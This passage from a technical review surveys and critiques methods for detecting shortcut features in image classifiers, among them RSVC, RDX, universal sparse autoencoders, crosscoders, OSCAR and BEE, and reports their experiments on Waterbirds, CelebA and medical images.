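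TEXTER can suggest possible shortcuts. For a goldfish, it described the features behind two ResNets' predictions with phrases about bright orange colour, but described those behind a vision transformer's prediction as "glass aquarium".

TEXTER uses the same affine map, so it can still lose or misname features. It also applies the map to artificial images, although the map was fitted on photographs. An auditor who looks at the concept image may still notice a cue that the phrases leave out.

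### Caption-driven explanation: replacing parts of CLIP

In *Caption-Driven Explainability*, Koller, Dravid and colleagues (2025) insert parts of the classifier into CLIP instead of fitting a map between the two models' feature spaces. Each filter in a convolutional network produces a grid of numbers called an activation map. The researchers correlate the classifier's activation maps with CLIP's over the training images, then replace maps in four of CLIP's layers with the most similar ones from the classifier, rescaled to match. Finally, they measure how image similarity to a few captions changes from the original CLIP to the altered one, which removes any preference CLIP already had.

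Koller and colleagues tested this on a ResNet-50 trained to tell handwritten fives from eights. In its training data, every five was red and every eight was green. The altered CLIP responded more to captions about colour than to captions about shape. When they trained a new classifier on grey versions of the digits, captions about shape got the stronger response.

The method detected the planted bias where a heatmap would help little, because the colour and the shape occupy the same pixels. But this is one experiment with one very strong cue, and the auditor had to suspect colour before writing the captions.

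Koller and colleagues could transfer only 3,840 of the classifier's 22,720 activation maps, or 16.9%. Since they choose the maps by their similarity to CLIP's, a feature with no counterpart in CLIP is likely to be left out, as it would be in an affine map. The matching also uses biased images. If every five is red, a map that responds to red and a map that responds to fives are active on the same strokes, so one could replace the other. The method still gave the right answer here, but the experiment doesn't show how often such mismatches occur.

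### Language-anchored decomposition: fitting in the other direction

Akash, Bhusal and colleagues (2026), in *Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On*, reverse the fit and use CLIP's concept scores to predict the classifier's activations. For each class, a language model proposes 25 concepts, such as "pointy ears" for cats. CLIP scores every concept at every position in a grid over the image, with a small red circle marking the position. These scores form a table $S$, with one row per position and one column per concept. If $A$ holds the classifier's activations at the same positions, the method solves

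$$\min_{V \ge 0}\; \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert A - S V^\top \rVert_F^2 .$$

This is NMF with the amounts fixed in advance, so we only solve for the concept vectors, the columns of $V$, and each vector has a name from the start.

The reversal partly answers the first objection. If the classifier encodes a feature that the 25 concepts can't account for, that feature adds to the reconstruction error, which the auditor can measure. In Text-To-Concept, the same feature could be lost without affecting the fit. But the auditor can't tell from the error what is missing, and a language model given only the class name is unlikely to propose a source tag as a concept.

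Akash and colleagues tested the method on 500 ImageNet classes with a ResNet-34. They measured how well the prediction recovers when the top concepts are added back (insertion) and how far it deteriorates when they are removed (deletion). The method scored 0.973 on insertion and 0.902 on deletion. FACE, which fits unnamed concepts to the classifier's outputs as well as its activations, scored 0.952 and 0.939, and CRAFT scored 0.918 and 0.808. Akash and colleagues also report that replacing CLIP's fixed scores with learned amounts preserved accuracy but sharply reduced the deletion score.

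These tests give more direct evidence of what the classifier relies on than Text-To-Concept's do, because they change the classifier's activations and observe the output. They show that a vector matters to the classifier, but not that its name is right. For a new image, the method keeps the same vectors and finds how much of each one best reproduces the activations, without using CLIP's scores. A vector can therefore be active where the concept it is named after is absent.

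Scoring each position separately only partly answers the second objection, about biased fitting data. As with activations recorded per patch, it does not fully separate the bird from the water. CLIP processes the whole image, so its score for water may be high even where the red circle is on the bird. Each fit also uses images from a single class, which, as with CRAFT, provide little evidence for telling bird and water apart.

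## Comparing two models concept by concept

Translation can describe a classifier's features only in terms of concepts that CLIP has. An auditor can instead keep the two models' activations separate and identify which concepts they share and which only one of them has. A concept found only in the audited classifier is a candidate shortcut. Three methods from 2025 make this kind of comparison, but their purpose is to find differences between models in general, so whether a difference indicates a shortcut needs separate examination.

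### RSVC: predicting one model's concepts from the other

RSVC is the method with which Kondapaneni and colleagues found the bluejay's tail in one network but not in another. It builds a separate dictionary for each model and each class:

1. Take the images that each model assigns to the class, cut every image into 16 patches, and enlarge the patches to full size.
2. Factorise each model's activations into ten concepts, using NMF for ResNets and a variant that allows negative numbers for vision transformers.
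3. Pool the two models' patches and calculate how much of each concept every patch contains.

If two concepts represent the same thing, their amounts should rise and fall together over the same patches. The RSVC similarity measure that needs less computation therefore takes each concept in one model and finds its highest correlation with any concept in the other. But the result depends on how each dictionary divides features into concepts. If one dictionary has a single concept for a dog's ears and snout while the other has two, the best match will be poor even though both models represent both parts. This measure therefore can't show that a concept is missing, and Kondapaneni and colleagues treat it as a rough lower bound.

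The other measure ignores the second model's dictionary and uses all of its activations. Let $U_1$ hold the amounts of the first model's concepts in each of $n$ patches, and $A_2$ the second model's activations on the same patches. A regression finds the weights $B$ that best predict one from the other:

$$\min_B \; \tfrac{1}{n}\,\lVert A_2 B - U_1 \rVert_F^2 + \lambda \lVert B \rVert_1 .$$

The penalty, with $\lambda = 0.1$, keeps most weights at zero. The similarity score of concept $j$ is the correlation between its predicted and actual amounts on new images:

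$$s_j = \mathrm{corr}\big((A_2 B)_j,\; (U_1)_j\big).$$

A score near 1 means that the second model's activations contain the concept, and a score near 0 means that the concept can't be predicted linearly from them. Kondapaneni and colleagues also predict each concept from its own model's activations, as a baseline for how predictable it is.

An auditor can't tell from a low score how the two models differ. They may agree on the concept's top images and disagree only on the rest. RSVC therefore shows three sets of patches: those where the concept is strongest, those where the prediction is much too high, and those where it is much too low.

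### A planted pink square

To test RSVC on a known difference, Kondapaneni and colleagues trained two ResNet-18s from scratch on NABirds, a collection of North American bird photographs. In the first network's training data, a small pink square appeared at a random position on 70% of the pictures of common eiders, which are sea ducks. In the second network's data, the square appeared on half the pictures of every species, so it gave no information about the species. Both networks reached about 34% accuracy on a test set in which every eider picture had the square.

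One of the first network's eider concepts responded to the square, and its similarity score was close to 0. Two other eider concepts, one for black-and-white plumage and one for a water background, had high scores. RSVC had therefore isolated the planted shortcut while still matching the other two concepts. However, water behind a sea duck could also be a shortcut, and the comparison gave no reason to suspect it because both networks had the concept.

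The second network was also an unusually convenient comparison because it was trained to ignore pink squares, which CLIP and DINOv2 were not. If their activations encode a pink square at all, the regression will probably detect it and RSVC will score the square as shared. The score measures whether a concept is present in the reference model, so it can be high even if only the audited classifier uses that concept to choose a label.

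### What RSVC found in real models

Kondapaneni and colleagues then compared four pairs of networks. Three pairs consisted of ResNets and vision transformers of different sizes trained on ImageNet. The fourth paired DINO, the predecessor of DINOv2, with MAE, which learns by filling in hidden parts of images. Both were fine-tuned for NABirds.

Most concepts had a similarity score above 0.6. To test whether the differences mattered, the researchers estimated each concept's importance from how the class score changes as the amount of the concept rises from zero to its actual value. Every pair of models except DINO and MAE had several concepts with low or medium similarity and medium or high importance.

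They also ran a replacement test, in which they swapped a concept's amounts in one model for those predicted from the other, rebuilt the activations, and ran the rest of the network. Lower similarity scores went with larger changes in the class scores for important concepts, while swapping unimportant concepts had no effect. This is better evidence than the correlation alone because it connects a difference between the models to one model's output.

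Some of the concepts that only one model had look like shortcuts. For "barbell", a ResNet-50 had a concept for hands lifting a barbell. The prediction of this concept from a small vision transformer was too high for weight plates and too low for people. Hands are not part of a barbell, so an auditor should follow this up. The same vision transformer had a "strawberry" concept for mixed fruit, which the ResNet-50 couldn't reproduce. RSVC's scores can't distinguish these apparent shortcuts from concepts for parts of the object itself, such as the bluejay's tail.

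The number of dissimilar concepts also depends on choices unrelated to shortcuts. Doubling the number of concepts per class from 10 to 20 disproportionately increased the number of dissimilar ones. The random seed also had some effect. Two copies of DINO fine-tuned with different seeds had an average similarity of 0.89, compared with 0.80 for DINO and MAE. An auditor could train the audited classifier twice with different seeds and use the similarity between the two copies as a baseline.

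In another experiment, Kondapaneni and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 without any of the 169 waterbird classes, then retrained only its final layer on all the birds. Its accuracy was 25%, against 34% for a network trained on everything, but the number of dissimilar concepts rose only slightly. Adding photographs of cars to the training data changed that number much more. A short list of model-only concepts is therefore weak evidence that two models classify in the same way.

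### RDX: comparing how two models group images

Separate dictionaries can also look the same when the models differ. *Representational Difference Explanations* (Kondapaneni, Mac Aodha and Perona, 2025) reports an experiment that compared a small network at two points in its training on handwritten 3s, 5s and 8s, first at 94% accuracy and then at the end, at 98%. The top images of the NMF concepts were nearly identical for the two versions, because the differences lay in images with smaller amounts of each concept. The top images from a sparse autoencoder misleadingly suggested that the weaker version separated the digits better.

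Their method, RDX, has no dictionary and needs no training. It looks for images that model $A$ places close together and model $B$ does not:

1. Record both models' activations for the same images and calculate the distance between every pair of images in each model.
2. Replace the distances with ranks, so that an image's nearest neighbour is at distance 1, the next at distance 2, and so on. This makes the two models comparable.
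3. Compare the ranks $d^A_{ij}$ and $d^B_{ij}$ for each pair of images:

$$G_{ij} = \tanh\!\left(\gamma\,\frac{d^A_{ij} - d^B_{ij}}{\min(d^A_{ij},\, d^B_{ij})}\right).$$

4. Convert $G_{ij}$ to an affinity, $\exp(-\beta G_{ij})$, which is large when only model $A$ treats the two images as similar. Cluster the images by affinity and discard the cluster with the lowest average.
5. From each remaining cluster, show one image and the neighbours with which it has the highest affinities, usually nine images in all.

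Dividing by the smaller rank gives the most weight to rank differences between close neighbours. Suppose $\gamma = 0.1$ and $\beta = 5$. If two images have rank 1 in model $A$ and rank 101 in model $B$, then $G_{ij}$ is almost exactly −1 and the affinity is about 148. If the ranks are 500 and 600, the difference is again 100, but $G_{ij}$ is only −0.02 and the affinity is about 1.1. Swapping the models and repeating the procedure gives the groups that only model $B$ forms.

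### Testing RDX on known differences

Kondapaneni and colleagues tested RDX on networks trained on digit images with planted differences. They trained one network with every 5 labelled as a 3, so that it would mix the two digits. They trained others with some digits mirrored, and either kept the original labels or gave the mirrored digits new ones. RDX's groups showed the planted difference in every comparison. NMF and $k$-means produced at most two relevant groups out of six.

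A more realistic test used 112 predicted concept scores to describe each CUB photograph, then deleted one score, such as "spotted wing". The groups of photographs found only in the reduced version mixed birds with and without spotted wings, while those found only in the full version were mostly of birds with spotted wings. The groups from a form of NMF were unrelated to wings.

Another measure is how often two images in a group are closer in model $A$ than in model $B$. Random pairs would give a rate of about 0.5. RDX scored higher than every dictionary method. In a comparison between a normal digit network and the one that mixed 3s and 5s, two versions of RDX scored between 0.63 and 0.97, depending on the direction of the comparison and how distance was measured. But RDX chooses its groups by almost the same criterion, so its higher scores are expected and are less convincing than the visible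 match with the planted differences.

RDX is also faster than a sparse autoencoder, taking 33 seconds on 5,000 CUB images compared with more than ten minutes. But its memory use grows with the square of the number of images, and Kondapaneni and colleagues haven't tried it on much larger collections.

### Groups that only one vision model forms

Kondapaneni and colleagues then used RDX to compare DINO with DINOv2 on ImageNet photographs of gibbons, siamangs and spider monkeys. The groups that only DINO formed included siamangs on grass, distant animals among branches, and assorted primates behind fencing. Those that only DINOv2 formed included siamangs in varied surroundings and gibbons with white cheeks. This suggests that DINO groups images more by background than DINOv2 does. Yet linear classifiers trained on the two models' activations were almost equally accurate, at 91.8% for DINO and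 92.1% for DINOv2. A classifier need not use the background even if the model groups images by it, and RDX does not use the classifier's output.

Before comparing two models, the auditor can also apply a linear transformation to one of them to make them as alike as possible. In a comparison of CLIP with a version fine-tuned on iNaturalist, a collection of wildlife photographs, a group of maples in autumn colours disappeared from the results after this step. Both models could represent the colours, but the fine-tuned one gave them less weight before the transformation. This step helps show what a model can represent, but it could remove useful evidence from an audit, because a shortcut may be a cue that both models represent and only the classifier weights heavily. Running RDX with and without the transformation would avoid that loss.

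### Universal sparse autoencoders: one dictionary for several models

RSVC and RDX compare models in pairs, and neither gives an auditor a common list of concepts. In *Universal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues trained one sparse autoencoder on three models at once: DINOv2, SigLIP (which learns from images and texts much as CLIP does), and a vision transformer trained on ImageNet labels.

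Each model $i$ has its own encoder $\Psi^{(i)}$ and its own set of dictionary vectors $D^{(i)}$, but entry number 500, for instance, should stand for the same concept in all three. In each training step, the method picks one model at random and encodes its activations $A^{(i)}$ into a sparse code. It then uses that code to reconstruct the activations of every model on the same images. With $M$ models, the loss is

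$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{j=1}^{M} \big\lVert A^{(j)} - \Psi^{(i)}(A^{(i)})\, D^{(j)} \big\rVert_F .$$

The step updates only the chosen model's encoder and dictionary vectors. DINOv2's activations can help reconstruct SigLIP's only if the code contains something that both models represent.

The shared dictionary has 6,144 entries. When it encoded and reconstructed each model's own activations, it explained 77% of the variance for DINOv2, 61% for SigLIP and 59% for the supervised transformer. SAEs trained separately on each model explained about 80%, 70% and 70%, respectively. Some of the information the shared dictionary loses could be specific to one model, and this is the information an auditor most needs.

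To see whether an entry belongs to one model or several, Thasarathan and colleagues counted how often it was active in each. If $p_i$ is model $i$'s share of the entry's activations, the firing entropy is

$$-\frac{1}{\log M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} p_i \log p_i .$$

The score is 1 when a dictionary entry is active equally often in all the models and 0 when it is active in only one. With three models, an entry active equally often in two and never in the third scores 0.63. More than 1,000 entries scored at or near 1, and the distribution had a second peak around 0.6. Few entries scored below 0.2, so few were specific to one model.

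An entry can have high entropy even if the models respond to different images, because it could be active equally often in each model but on different patches. When an entry was active on a patch in DINOv2, it was active on that patch in all three models about 27% of the time on average, compared with 34% for SigLIP and 33% for the supervised transformer. For roughly the 100 most important entries, the rate was 50 to 80%.

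Thasarathan and colleagues conclude that the most important concepts are also the most widely shared. Across all entries, importance correlated at 0.63 with how often the three models activated an entry together. But they measured importance by an entry's contribution to reconstruction, which grows with how strongly and how often the entry is active, so part of the correlation comes from how they defined the two quantities. The correlation also doesn't show how much a concept affects a classifier's label.

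Entries specific to DINOv2 responded to tilted views, the corners of boxes, and lines converging on a vanishing point. Those specific to SigLIP often responded to both an object and the word for it, such as star shapes and the word "star". These differences fit how the models were trained, and an auditor would have no reason to call most of them shortcuts.

Thasarathan and colleagues also matched the shared entries with those of separately trained SAEs. Only 38% of the entries for the supervised transformer, 26% for DINOv2 and 23% for SigLIP had a match with a cosine similarity above 0.5. They point out that joint training favours concepts that all the models represent, while a separate SAE can keep any concept that helps with its own model. Another likely cause is that TopK dictionaries vary so much between training runs that many entries would fail to match even if each SAE covered only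 one model.

### Crosscoders and the bias towards shared features

Research on language models gives more direct evidence of this preference. A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder that builds one code from two models' activations on the same input and reconstructs both sets of activations from it. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) explains why a standard crosscoder tends to find features (dictionary entries) that both models share. Training minimises the sum of the two models' reconstruction errors, so a feature that helps reconstruct both models' activations reduces the loss more than one that gives the same benefit for only one model.

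Suppose a crosscoder for two X-ray models has room for one more entry. An entry for ribs would reduce each model's reconstruction error by 4 units, or 8 in total. An entry for a scanner mark that only the audited classifier detects would reduce that classifier's reconstruction error by 6 and leave the other's unchanged. The rib entry would therefore reduce the crosscoder's total error more, while the scanner mark entry would be better for an SAE trained only on the audited classifier. In a universal SAE with three models, the rib entry's advantage would be larger, since it could reduce the total error by 12.

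Jiralerspong and Bricken tested the bias on artificial data with 2,048 known concepts, of which 102 belonged to only one of two models. Every type of crosscoder they tried learned the exclusive concepts later than the shared ones. When the dictionary was too small for all the concepts, the standard crosscoder missed many more of the exclusive ones than their alternative.

The alternative reserves some entries for each model and prevents them from contributing to the other model's reconstruction, which removes the advantage of sharing them. The reserved entries recovered more of the exclusive concepts, but usually with more false positives, which either represented shared concepts or matched no concept. If an audit later tests each candidate by changing the image, a few false candidates are usually less harmful than a missed shortcut.

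They also compared two language models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, reserving 5% of the entries for each. One of Qwen's reserved entries controlled how closely its answers followed the Chinese Communist Party's positions, and one of Llama's controlled claims of American superiority. The standard crosscoder found a broad version of the first and missed the second. But most reserved entries did not correspond to any meaningful difference in behaviour. Across three training runs, the broad entry for party positions appeared every time, and the one for American superiority appeared twice.

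Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati (2026) offer weaker support in *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models*. They trained two small language models from scratch, one that uses all its weights for each token and one that uses only some. A standard crosscoder classed many features as shared even though the two models' dictionary vectors for them had a cosine similarity near zero. The researchers take this as a sign that the crosscoder overestimates how much the models share. But two networks trained separately have no common set of directions, so the vectors for a concept they do share could also have a similarity near zero.

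None of these crosscoder experiments used image classifiers. The bias should still occur in universal SAEs, because their training also sums the reconstruction errors of several models. It would affect an audit most when the shortcut is rare and absent from the reference model. The source tag in PASCAL VOC could be such a case, since a dictionary entry for such a small cue would only slightly reduce the reconstruction error, even for the audited classifier.

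A shared entry can also hide a shortcut by combining two different concepts. If birds and water appear together in most images, one entry could stand for the bird in the reference model and the water in the audited classifier. The entry would be active on nearly the same images in both models, so the auditor would see a shared "waterbird" concept. A broad collection of images would make this less likely, as with a dictionary for a single model.

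### From a model-only concept to a shortcut

Comparing CLIP with its fine-tuned version shows how hard it is to interpret a concept that only one model has. Kondapaneni and colleagues ran RDX on photographs of four kinds of maple and trained a linear classifier on each model's activations. The fine-tuned model's classifier was more accurate overall, at 79.6% against 75.2% for CLIP's.

One group that only the fine-tuned model formed contained nine sugar maples, photographed in different seasons and against different backgrounds. The fine-tuned model's classifier identified seven correctly and CLIP's identified five, so the difference looks like expertise. An auditor using CLIP as the reference would be wrong to penalise the fine-tuned model for recognising the leaves better.

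Another group of nine pictures showed young, bushy trees around rocks and waterways, and seven of the pictures were of silver maples. The fine-tuned model's classifier was right on eight of the nine and CLIP's on four. The fine-tuned model may have learned what young silver maples look like, or it may use the rocks and water as a cue. Kondapaneni and colleagues suggest that it associates this kind of scene with silver maples, and that this works well on this dataset. Because a shortcut would also work well on this dataset, higher accuracy doesn't show which explanation is right, and nine pictures are too few to show how large the advantage is. To tell the explanations apart, an auditor would need pictures of silver maples in other places, or edited pictures with the surroundings changed.

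Jiralerspong and Bricken also caution that when a feature is exclusive to one model, the other may still have the underlying concept in a different form. This applies to image models too. If an audited classifier has one direction for "forest" and the reference model spreads the same information over several, a method that matches features one to one could report "forest" as unique to the classifier. RSVC's regression is less vulnerable to this error because it can combine all of the reference model's activations.

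The same flexibility can make a missing concept look shared. If 95% of the birds are on their usual background, as in the translation example, a reference model that represents only the kind of bird predicts the water with a correlation of $2 \times 0.95 - 1 = 0.9$, and RSVC would count water as shared. Balancing the backgrounds would again reveal the difference. RSVC also reduces the problem by cutting the images into patches. RDX compares whole photographs, so it needs a balanced collection more than RSVC does.

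If both models have a shortcut in the same form, such as the water behind the eiders, it will not appear as a difference on any set of images. The auditor therefore also has to review the important shared concepts and judge whether each one is part of what the label means.

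## Comparing a classifier with a less biased counterpart or its own starting point

CLIP and DINOv2 were not trained for the audited classifier's task, so a difference between either model and the classifier may come from the task rather than from a shortcut. A reference that does the same task removes much of this ambiguity. The auditor can train a counterpart on data in which the suspected cue no longer predicts the label, or compare a fine-tuned classifier with the model its developers started from.

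### OSCAR: three models and one set of image regions

Achara and colleagues call their three-model method OSCAR. In their CelebA experiment, the audited classifier learned hair colour from 10,000 faces, including only 25 blond men and 25 non-blond women. The counterpart learned the same task from all 1,374 available blond men and 2,500 faces from each of the other three groups. The attribute model learned to predict gender from the counterpart's training images.

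The comparison has five steps:

1. Make a heatmap for each model on every test image. The default method, Grad-CAM, shows where in the last convolutional layer the evidence for the predicted class lies.
2. Divide the images into regions and average the heatmap within each one. The regions can be squares of a grid, patches that follow common edges or, for brain scans, the areas of an anatomical atlas.
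3. Rank the regions of each image from most to least important.
4. Take each region's median rank over all the test images, which gives one profile per model.
5. Correlate the three profiles.

Averaging keeps large regions from ranking higher just because of their size, and ranking removes differences in scale between the models' heatmaps.

A plain correlation between the audited classifier and the attribute model can mislead, because any two models that ignore the corners of a photograph will agree to some extent. OSCAR's main measure is therefore a partial correlation, the agreement that remains after accounting for the counterpart. With $A$ for the audited classifier, $S$ for the attribute model and $B$ for the balanced counterpart, it equals

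$$\rho_{AS\cdot B} = \frac{\rho_{AS} - \rho_{AB}\,\rho_{SB}}{\sqrt{(1-\rho_{AB}^2)(1-\rho_{SB}^2)}} .$$

Suppose the audited classifier and the attribute model correlate at 0.64. If each also correlates at 0.8 with the counterpart, their partial correlation given the counterpart is 0, since the counterpart accounts for all of their agreement. If each correlates at only 0.3 with the counterpart, the partial correlation is 0.60. In that case, the audited classifier departs from the counterpart in the same regions as the attribute model does, which signals a shortcut.

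### What the correlations detected

Achara and colleagues planted strong biases in CelebA, in chest X-rays from CheXpert and in brain scans from ADNI. The label was pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) in CheXpert and Alzheimer's disease in ADNI, and the biasing attribute in both was sex. The planted pattern held for 99.5% of the training images in CelebA and CheXpert, and for all but 29 of the 1,347 scans in ADNI.

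For ResNet-50, the partial correlations were 0.96 to 0.97 on CelebA, 0.90 to 0.92 on CheXpert and 0.89 on ADNI, and they changed little with how the images were divided. For InceptionV3, another convolutional network, they were about 0.85 on CelebA and 0.76 to 0.80 on CheXpert.

Biases this strong are easy to detect, so the results for weaker biases matter more. Achara and colleagues weakened the biases by raising the share of exceptions in steps to 40% of the training images. Worst-group accuracy rose and the partial correlation fell, towards zero on CheXpert and below zero on CelebA. They suggest that the correlation turns negative when the cue is in a particular place, such as the lower part of the face. On X-rays, by contrast, the cues to sex may be spread out, for example in the shadow of breast tissue.

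This explanation is plausible, but it rests on two datasets. The negative values also mean that zero isn't the expected result for a sound classifier. To interpret a value such as 0.3, an auditor would need to train several classifiers with known amounts of bias on the same data and compare the audited one with them.

OSCAR's significance test has a related weakness. It shuffles the regions 10,000 times and checks how often chance produces an equally strong correlation. But for an image of this size, a ResNet-50's last convolutional layer yields only a 7-by-7 map, which the software enlarges. The 256 regions cut from the enlarged map aren't independent measurements, so the p-values are probably too small. The repeated training runs are more reassuring, since the partial correlation on CelebA changed little between random seeds.

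Achara and colleagues also tried a simpler check, training a linear classifier to predict the attribute from each model's features. For ResNet-50 on CelebA, the linear classifier predicted gender with an AUC of 0.982 from the audited classifier's features and 0.972 from the counterpart's (guessing would give 0.5). The check therefore barely distinguished the two models, although the counterpart had far higher worst-group accuracy.

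### Regions instead of named concepts

OSCAR reports its results as image regions, so the auditor needs no concept dictionary and avoids split, unstable and misnamed entries. The cue also doesn't have to be visible to people. Clinicians generally can't identify the features in a brain scan that indicate a patient's sex, but the attribute model for ADNI predicted sex correctly 79.3% of the time.

A heatmap shows where the cue is, but the auditor has to work out what it is. On CelebA, the regions that contributed most were in the lower part of the face, which could mean beards, jaws or lipstick. A dictionary might separate these, which all appear in the same place on a heatmap.

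OSCAR could entirely miss a shortcut that occupies the same pixels as the object. For example, hair length is a cue to gender, and a classifier that mistakes long hair for blond hair still uses the correct region of the image, the hair. The counterpart uses that region too, so the partial correlation discounts the agreement.

The median profile also requires that a region show roughly the same thing in every image. This is true of cropped faces, frontal X-rays and brain scans aligned to an atlas, but not of bird photographs, where the bird can appear anywhere in the frame.

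### Grouping images by where the evidence lies

*Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups*, published in August 2026, relaxes the last requirement by computing the correlations separately for each image. For region $i$ of an image, let $z_{1,i}$ and $z_{2,i}$ be what remains of the audited classifier's and the attribute model's ranks after a regression on the counterpart's, rescaled to a standard deviation of 1. Over $R$ regions, the partial correlation is

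$$\rho_{\text{shortcut}} = \frac{1}{R-1}\sum_{i=1}^{R} z_{1,i}\, z_{2,i} ,$$

so each product is one region's contribution, and together they form a shortcut map. Swapping the attribute model and the counterpart gives a task map, which shows where the audited classifier agrees with the counterpart beyond what the attribute model explains. The method keeps the positive contributions, joins the two maps into one row per image and factorises the rows with NMF, usually into eight recurring patterns. An image can belong to several of these "shortcut groups" to different degrees.

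The maps need careful reading because the product of two negative numbers is positive. A region that both models rank as less important than expected counts as much as one that both rank as more important. A high value therefore doesn't prove that the classifier used the region.

The researchers tested ResNet-50 and a vision transformer on CelebA, CheXpert, Waterbirds and two further medical collections, Camelyon17 and ISIC2019. In Camelyon17, the label is tumour tissue and the cue is the hospital. In ISIC2019, the label is melanoma and the cue is the collection the picture came from. For the vision transformer on Waterbirds, the researchers compared the maps with outlines of the birds, which cover 13.4% of the average image. In the map for the whole dataset, 57.5% of the strongest task regions lay on the bird, compared with 7.9% of the strongest shortcut regions.

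The groups also help find errors. The researchers estimated each group's error rate on half of the test images and used it to rank the other half by risk. The riskiest 20% contained between 32% and 74% of the errors, depending on the dataset and the network.

However, ranking images only by low task alignment, without grouping them, found more errors in nine of the ten combinations of dataset and network. Ranking only by high shortcut alignment found just 17 to 37%, at times no better than chance. Errors were thus more strongly associated with low attention to the object than with high attention to the regions the attribute model used. Grouping is mainly useful for showing that a dataset contains several patterns, which a single average map would blur together.

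### Changing the regions at test time

If the maps show which regions a classifier relies on, changing those regions should change its predictions. Achara and colleagues rescaled the features just before the network pools them over the image, weakening regions that matched the attribute model and strengthening those that matched the counterpart. Worst-group accuracy, in percent, changed as follows.

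| Dataset and network | Unchanged | Rescaled by the map | Rescaled by a displaced map |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA, ResNet-50 | 20.8 | 74.8 | 21.1 |
| CelebA, InceptionV3 | 17.2 | 38.0 | 27.1 |
| CheXpert, ResNet-50 | 25.9 | 30.3 | 21.2 |
| CheXpert, InceptionV3 | 34.6 | 33.4 | 26.1 |

The displaced maps contain the same values in the wrong places, so location matters on CelebA. But the procedure both strengthens the hair and weakens the face, and either change could have produced the gain. Achara and colleagues also tuned the strength of both changes for worst-group accuracy on images with group labels.

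*Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* separates task regions from shortcut regions by masking an eighth of each image. For ResNet-50 on Waterbirds, masking the strongest task regions lowered accuracy by 26.5 points, compared with 8.7 for random regions. Masking the strongest shortcut regions raised accuracy by 1.3 points. It did not narrow the gap between the best and worst groups, although one would expect a narrower gap if the classifier had lost its shortcut. Water or forest fills most of a Waterbirds picture, so masking an eighth of the picture probably leaves the cue intact.

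Rescaling features inside the networks worked better. Weakening shortcut regions and strengthening task regions narrowed the gap on average in all ten combinations, by 0.1 to 12.8 points. Five rounds narrowed the gap for the vision transformer by 20.3 points on CheXpert and 17.7 on Waterbirds, but widened it for ResNet-50 on CheXpert by 6.2 points.

The vision transformer's gap on CheXpert fell from about 37 points to 17 after five rounds of interventions, while the balanced counterpart's gap was 10. On Waterbirds, the transformer's gap fell from 42 to 24, and the counterpart's was 6. An auditor who can train the counterpart already has a fairer classifier and could recommend using it instead, unless balancing the data lowers overall accuracy too much. The interventions are more useful as a test of the maps than as a repair.

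### Retraining the other two models

The maps depend on two models that the auditor trains, so training with a different random seed could change the maps. To measure this effect, the researchers kept the audited classifier fixed, retrained either the counterpart or the attribute model, and recomputed the groups. The new groups' maps closely matched the old ones, with cosine similarities between 0.94 and 1.00. However, even unrelated groups might score fairly high, because the maps contain no negative values and each averages many images.

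The ranking of risky images was less stable. The table gives the percentage of errors in the riskiest 20% of images for four of the ten combinations, including the two with the largest drops.

| Dataset and network | Original models | Counterpart retrained | Attribute model retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA, vision transformer | 68.1 | 65.4 | 67.4 |
| CheXpert, vision transformer | 58.9 | 46.5 | 58.7 |
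| CheXpert, ResNet-50 | 37.8 | 41.9 | 40.5 |
| Camelyon17, ResNet-50 | 53.9 | 38.5 | 59.4 |

Retraining the counterpart changed the result by up to 15.4 points, compared with at most 5.5 for retraining the attribute model. An auditor should therefore train several counterparts and check whether a finding holds for each of them. Because the retrained models still learn from the same images with the same architecture, this check accounts for random variation but doesn't show whether the counterpart shares the audited classifier's blind spots.

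### BEE: comparing a classifier with where it started

Păduraru, Barbalau and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Explainability and Embeddings*, avoid training a counterpart. Their method, BEE (earlier called WASP), examines what fine-tuning did to a classifier built on CLIP, and it reports named concepts:

1. Give the classifier's final layer one weight vector per class, and start each vector at CLIP's text vector for the class name.
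2. Train this layer on the new dataset while CLIP's image encoder stays fixed. The weight vector for class $k$ moves from its starting point $w_k^0$ to a new position $w_k^*$.
3. Have a captioning model describe the training images, and extract key phrases from the captions.
4. Remove phrases related to any class, using a language model and WordNet, a database of relations between words. The rest are "class-neutral" concepts.
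5. Score each remaining concept $c$ for each class, where $M(c)$ is CLIP's text vector for the concept:

$$s_k(c) = w_k^{*\top} M(c) - \min_{k'} w_{k'}^{*\top} M(c) .$$

A concept scores high if it is close to one class's weights and far from those of at least one other class. BEE sorts the concepts from highest to lowest score and keeps those up to the point where the scores level off.

For the ImageNet class "fire truck", the flagged concepts included "firemen". Firefighters often appear beside fire trucks in ImageNet but are not part of one. To test whether the classifier relied on them, Păduraru and colleagues generated 1,000 pictures of a peafowl and 1,000 of a peafowl with firemen, and checked by hand that the pictures matched the prompts. The classifier recognised every peafowl in the first set. In the second, it classified 5.3% of the pictures correctly and labelled 93.4% "fire truck",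 although no fire truck was present.

Adding shrimp and pasta to pictures of a Bernese mountain dog lowered accuracy from 99.8% to 10.6%, and 37.2% of the answers became "American lobster". More than half of the answers were neither the dog nor the lobster, so much of the drop may have come from putting a plate of food in the picture. A control with an unrelated object would have shown how much. A control matters less for the peafowl result, because nearly all the errors there went to the expected class.

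The peafowl pictures were artificial, which could have affected the classifier in other ways. Păduraru and colleagues repeated the test with another image generator, using 20 pictures of each kind. Accuracy fell from 100% to 50%, and the classifier labelled every picture it got wrong "fire truck". The effect therefore occurs with more than one generator, though its size evidently depends on the pictures.

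On Waterbirds, BEE also found the expected background concepts, such as "forest" and "bamboo" for landbirds and "lake" and "boat" for waterbirds. To test whether these names were useful, Păduraru and colleagues added them to the phrases CLIP uses for zero-shot classification. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose from 35.2% to 50.3%. B2T, a method that looks for keywords in the captions of misclassified images, reached 48.1%. On CelebA, BEE's concepts raised worst-group accuracy only from 72.8% to 73.1%.

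### What the starting point hides

Păduraru and colleagues describe the weights as drifting from the class name towards spurious concepts, but their score uses only the final weights. The drift towards a concept would be

$$(w_k^* - w_k^0)^\top M(c) ,$$

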